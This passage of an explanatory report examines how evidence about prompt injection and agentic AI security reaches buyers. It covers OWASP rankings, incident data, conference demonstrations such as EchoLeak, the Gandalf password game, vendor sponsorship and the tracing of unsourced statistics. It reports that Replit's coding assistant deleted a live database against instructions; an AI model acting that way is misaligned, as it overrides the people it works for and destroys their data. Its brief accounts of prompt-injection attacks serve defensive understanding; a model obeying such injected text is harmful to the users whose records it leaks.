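OWASP, the software security community, reaches more buyers than Willison's blog or Meta's. It publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, and in December 2025 it added a separate Top 10 for agents. In June 2026 it published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers.

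According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the June report linked nearly every type of risk to CVEs, vendors' advisories or reported breaches, whereas the 2025 edition had described plausible threats. The new edition tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents, and argued that the same team should handle accidents and attacks. In 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same excessive permissions.

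Help Net Security presents both rules of thumb, but describes Meta's as a limit on how many of Willison's three properties an agent may have. This omits the ability to change things, which Meta's rule also counts. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can access and delete private files, but can't send anything out, has only two of Willison's properties. A reader of the article would conclude that it can run unsupervised, but it has all three of Meta's properties and so needs supervision. Meta's own version is therefore the better guide for anyone buying an agent that can act on company records.

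The article's headline also goes further than its evidence. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list for agents, but that doesn't show how many incidents prompt injection caused. The article opens with the compromise of the LiteLLM package, which began with a stolen publishing key.

OWASP counted incidents for the next edition of its main list, published on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection ranked first for the third time. It would have missed the top 10 if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

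RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) compares an expert ranking, drawn from a survey of roughly 29 practitioners, with a ranking based on 6,639 labelled incidents from public sources, including CVEs and a collection of AI controversies. The incident-based ranking put prompt injection 12th. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings might agree moderately or no better than chance.

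OWASP says few clean cases of prompt injection reach a public database because companies work hard to stop it. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to justify a high ranking for any risk with few incidents. RockCyber has a better explanation, which fits the CVE rules described earlier: prompt injection usually has no patch and no particular version to list, so much of it is never counted.

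OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the new edition, but about 29 people answered the survey. The advice doesn't depend much on the exact ranking, though. OWASP tells developers to assume that hostile text will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Willison and Meta were promoting the same idea, and it would also limit the damage from an accident like Replit's.

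### Catalogues, names, conferences and games

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more useful to security staff than to the executives who approve a purchase. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, gives each technique an identifier and collects case studies. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate entries, which helps when companies use "prompt injection" to mean different things. A security team can use the identifiers to see which techniques its tests have covered, and OWASP now links its own list to these identifiers. But a buyer can't use the catalogue to find out whether a particular product is vulnerable.

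Government guidance is better at helping a buyer decide whether to use an AI product at all. The essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable, which a company selling one is less likely to say. Such guidance can change when others repeat it. Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* says the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, now "mandates" specific controls against prompt injection, although the framework is voluntary.

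AI vendors also publish advice, such as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which includes a checklist of first actions for heads of security. It points out that a valid password or key may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it should take there. A vendor knows its product best, but it also has an interest in presenting security as something the customer must configure.

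A conference demonstration shows people that an attack works on a product they recognise. Zenity presented its AgentFlayer attacks, including the one on Copilot Studio, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. An audience can see in a minute how a harmless-looking message leads to stolen records, which an advisory takes pages to explain. But a demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed beforehand, or whether the attack would work under another customer's settings.

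Researchers also give flaws memorable names, such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which attract journalists. Many flaws in hosted products have no CVE, so a name may also be the only convenient way for a customer to ask the vendor about one. However, people sometimes mistake a famous demonstration for an actual attack. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* cites EchoLeak, among other flaws, as evidence that attackers are "actively targeting" AI products in use, but as far as anyone outside Microsoft knows, only researchers have used it.

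Games let people try an attack. In Gandalf, which the Swiss company Lakera released in 2023, players trick a chatbot into revealing a password, and each level adds another defence. Someone who can't program may get through several levels in an afternoon, and is then unlikely to trust a simple filter. The game teaches less about attacks through email, because the player talks directly to the chatbot and doesn't hijack anyone else's request. Microsoft's email contest was more like those attacks, but it required much more effort from participants.

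To find ordinary flaws in self-hosted AI software, many companies rely on scanners that compare their systems with a list of known vulnerabilities. Expel checked whether three leading scanners could identify the flaws it considered most worrying in ten AI products. Coverage was 100% for Langflow and for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. For software from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Expel looked for three flaws in each scanner and found only two matches out of nine, or 22%. Actual coverage may be better, because the check left out some scanning modules and one of the scanner companies rarely publishes its identifiers. Still, a scan can come back clean because the scanner has no check for the flaw.

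### Research that sales pay for

As the case reports showed, most of the security companies behind the published attacks sell protection against them. They also help write the guidance buyers use to judge their products. OWASP announced four new sponsors with its 2026 list, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. The list's founder is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Lasso's *OWASP GenAI Security Project Release of Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* describes Lasso as a supporter of the project and a contributor to its lists.

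There is no evidence that a sponsor has bought a place on an OWASP list, and much of OWASP's advice, such as removing unnecessary permissions, requires no new product. The companies' influence is easier to see in how they explain the lists. Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI, recommends that firewall in its summary of the 2026 edition.

The co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for agents, said in OWASP's announcement that experts and incident data agreed most clearly about "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system can do more than its task requires. Invicti, another security company, says that the experts and the data fully agreed only on the disclosure of sensitive information, and Infosecurity Magazine also reports close agreement on that risk. Excessive agency is a serious problem, but a buyer who read only Zenity's comment would get the wrong idea about which risk had the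 strongest evidence.

Larger companies have bought many of these firms:

- In April 2025 Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Protect AI. One of Protect AI's filters was among the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.
- In September 2025 Cato Networks bought Aim Security, less than three months after Aim published EchoLeak.
- In the same month, F5 announced a deal for CalypsoAI and Check Point announced one for Lakera, the maker of Gandalf.
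- In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which had tested GPT-5.2 for jailbreaks.

A start-up that hopes for such a sale has good reason to find a spectacular attack and name it. None of these deals shows that a demonstration caused the purchase, since the buyers also got products, staff and customers. Under its deal, Promptfoo will belong to a vendor whose models it tested from outside. Inside access may improve its tests, but outsiders will have less reason to treat them as independent.

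The case for these companies is that they can fund research that bug bounties often don't cover. Anthropic and GitHub paid Aonan Guan a few hundred dollars in bounties, which is too little to employ a research team. A security company can employ one because a single well-known discovery may bring in customers worth far more than a bounty.

AI vendors also pay for research, but they have less reason to publish results that embarrass them. Academics face less commercial pressure, but they usually test published defences or simulated products. Without commercial researchers, buyers would probably know much less about the assistants they use. Buyers can reasonably accept a security company's proof that a flaw exists but doubt its claims about how common the flaw is and whether its product is the best remedy, since removing one of the assistant's permissions may be cheaper.

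### Tracing two statistics

A vendor can check a technical demonstration fairly easily by trying to reproduce it. Statistics are harder to verify, and people often copy them without looking for the original source.

One popular claim is that prompt injection appears in more than 73% of AI systems in use. Vectra AI says that the figure refers to deployments "assessed during security audits" and credits OWASP. Other websites credit different sources:

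| Website | What it claims about the 73% | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | Prompt injection "appears in" the deployments | OWASP |
| Intelligibberish (2026) | The same | Vectra |
| SoftwareSeni | The deployments had weaknesses | Cisco |
| Hive Security | The deployments had exploitable vulnerabilities | OWASP |

OWASP's 2025 list ranks prompt injection first, but its prompt injection entry doesn't give the percentage. OWASP published the list in November 2024, so it can't be the source for Hive Security's version of the claim, which refers to systems assessed in 2025.

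Obsidian Security has a sentence very like Vectra AI's. Obsidian's version cites the 2025 list and ends with the same words about security audits, but it describes prompt injection as appearing "consistently" and gives no number. One company may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third source. Obsidian could also have removed the number from an earlier version.

The trail therefore doesn't show who first published the figure, and such audits may have taken place. But none of the four websites identifies the auditors, the number of systems audited or the test used, and without that information the percentage means very little. Almost any product that gives outside text to a language model is open to some form of prompt injection, so an auditor could report nearly 100% by counting every weakness, or a much lower figure by counting only proven thefts.

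The second statistic came from a more respectable source, a working paper released in April 2025 by researchers at MIT Sloan, a business school, and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper was about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Its title claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. The text made the weaker claim that, among some 2,800 incidents, about 81% of those in 2024 were the work of groups that used AI. A group might use AI to translate a threatening message and still carry out the attack by ordinary means.

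The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that the paper claimed, without showing evidence, that nearly every major ransomware group used AI. MIT Sloan had taken the paper down by early November 2025, and one of its authors said the team was preparing an updated version.

The withdrawal shows that a number published under a university's name may not have been checked, especially in a working paper. It doesn't establish the true percentage or that anybody acted dishonestly. The paper had been available for about half a year when it was withdrawn, long enough for the number to reach presentations and sales material that nobody would correct.

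A buyer can do a simpler version of these checks. When a supplier quotes a percentage, the buyer can ask which document it came from, how many cases it was based on, and what counted as a case. If the supplier can only point to another supplier, the buyer can ignore the figure.

### Whether buyers act on what they learn

Buyers are hearing about AI security. OWASP says people downloaded its 2026 list more than 10,000 times in 48 hours. Acting on the list is harder than downloading it, because restricting an agent's permissions may mean giving up a feature that employees like.

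The World Economic Forum surveyed about 800 executives and security leaders for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. In the survey, 64% said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% the year before. This included 40% whose organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations did so only once.

This is the most encouraging evidence that companies are changing what they do, but a company could answer yes whether it sends suppliers a questionnaire or has its staff spend a week attacking each product. The answers don't show how many tools failed an assessment or what changed as a result. The Forum also didn't survey a random sample of companies or follow the same ones from year to year, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the rise.

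*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each. It counted a company as acknowledging an AI risk if any statement recognised that risk, even if the company didn't describe a response. Of the 100 largest companies, 35% acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, but only 15% acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems.

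Saeri and colleagues estimate that only 2.4% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged AI vulnerabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5% to 6.4%. They gave each of the top 100 a weight of one and each of 100 randomly chosen smaller companies a weight of nine. The 2.4% represents 24 companies, of which 15 are in the top 100 and nine are extrapolated from a single smaller company that mentioned the risk, so the estimate is less solid than it looks.

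These results don't contradict the Forum's. A company may test its AI tools carefully and say nothing in its annual report, because it sees no reason to advertise its weaknesses. Another may mention the risk to satisfy its lawyers, without doing anything about it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some action on AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to tell which risk the action addressed.

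Security companies ask more specific questions in their surveys, but their samples are often small or unrepresentative. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) is based on responses from just over 100 security leaders and system designers. People who answer a security company's survey about agents probably worry about agents more than most people do.

Vectra AI states that only 34.7% of organisations have deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection, but this figure may not show how many are well protected. It would include a company that buys a filter but might leave out one that follows Meta's rule by stopping its assistant from sending email, even though the second company would have stronger protection.

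Some products are also becoming less cautious by default. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent for several kinds of subscription. In this mode, the agent can take many actions without asking the user, and automated checks decide which ones to allow. This might be an improvement if users had been approving everything without reading it. But a buyer who learned in 2025 to rely on human approval needs to check whether the product still asks for it.

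No published study seems to have linked a particular demonstration to what buyers then bought or changed. Spending on AI security is growing, but it would probably grow as companies adopted more AI even if nobody had reported a flaw. The acquisitions show that security companies expect demand, but they don't show that any customer became safer.

Vendors could fairly easily measure the effect of a demonstration. Microsoft, for example, could count how many customers turned on the setting that reportedly keeps outside emails away from Copilot, and when. A jump in the week after Aim published its account of EchoLeak would suggest that the publicity had worked, particularly if customers who had received only the standard security notice turned it on less often.
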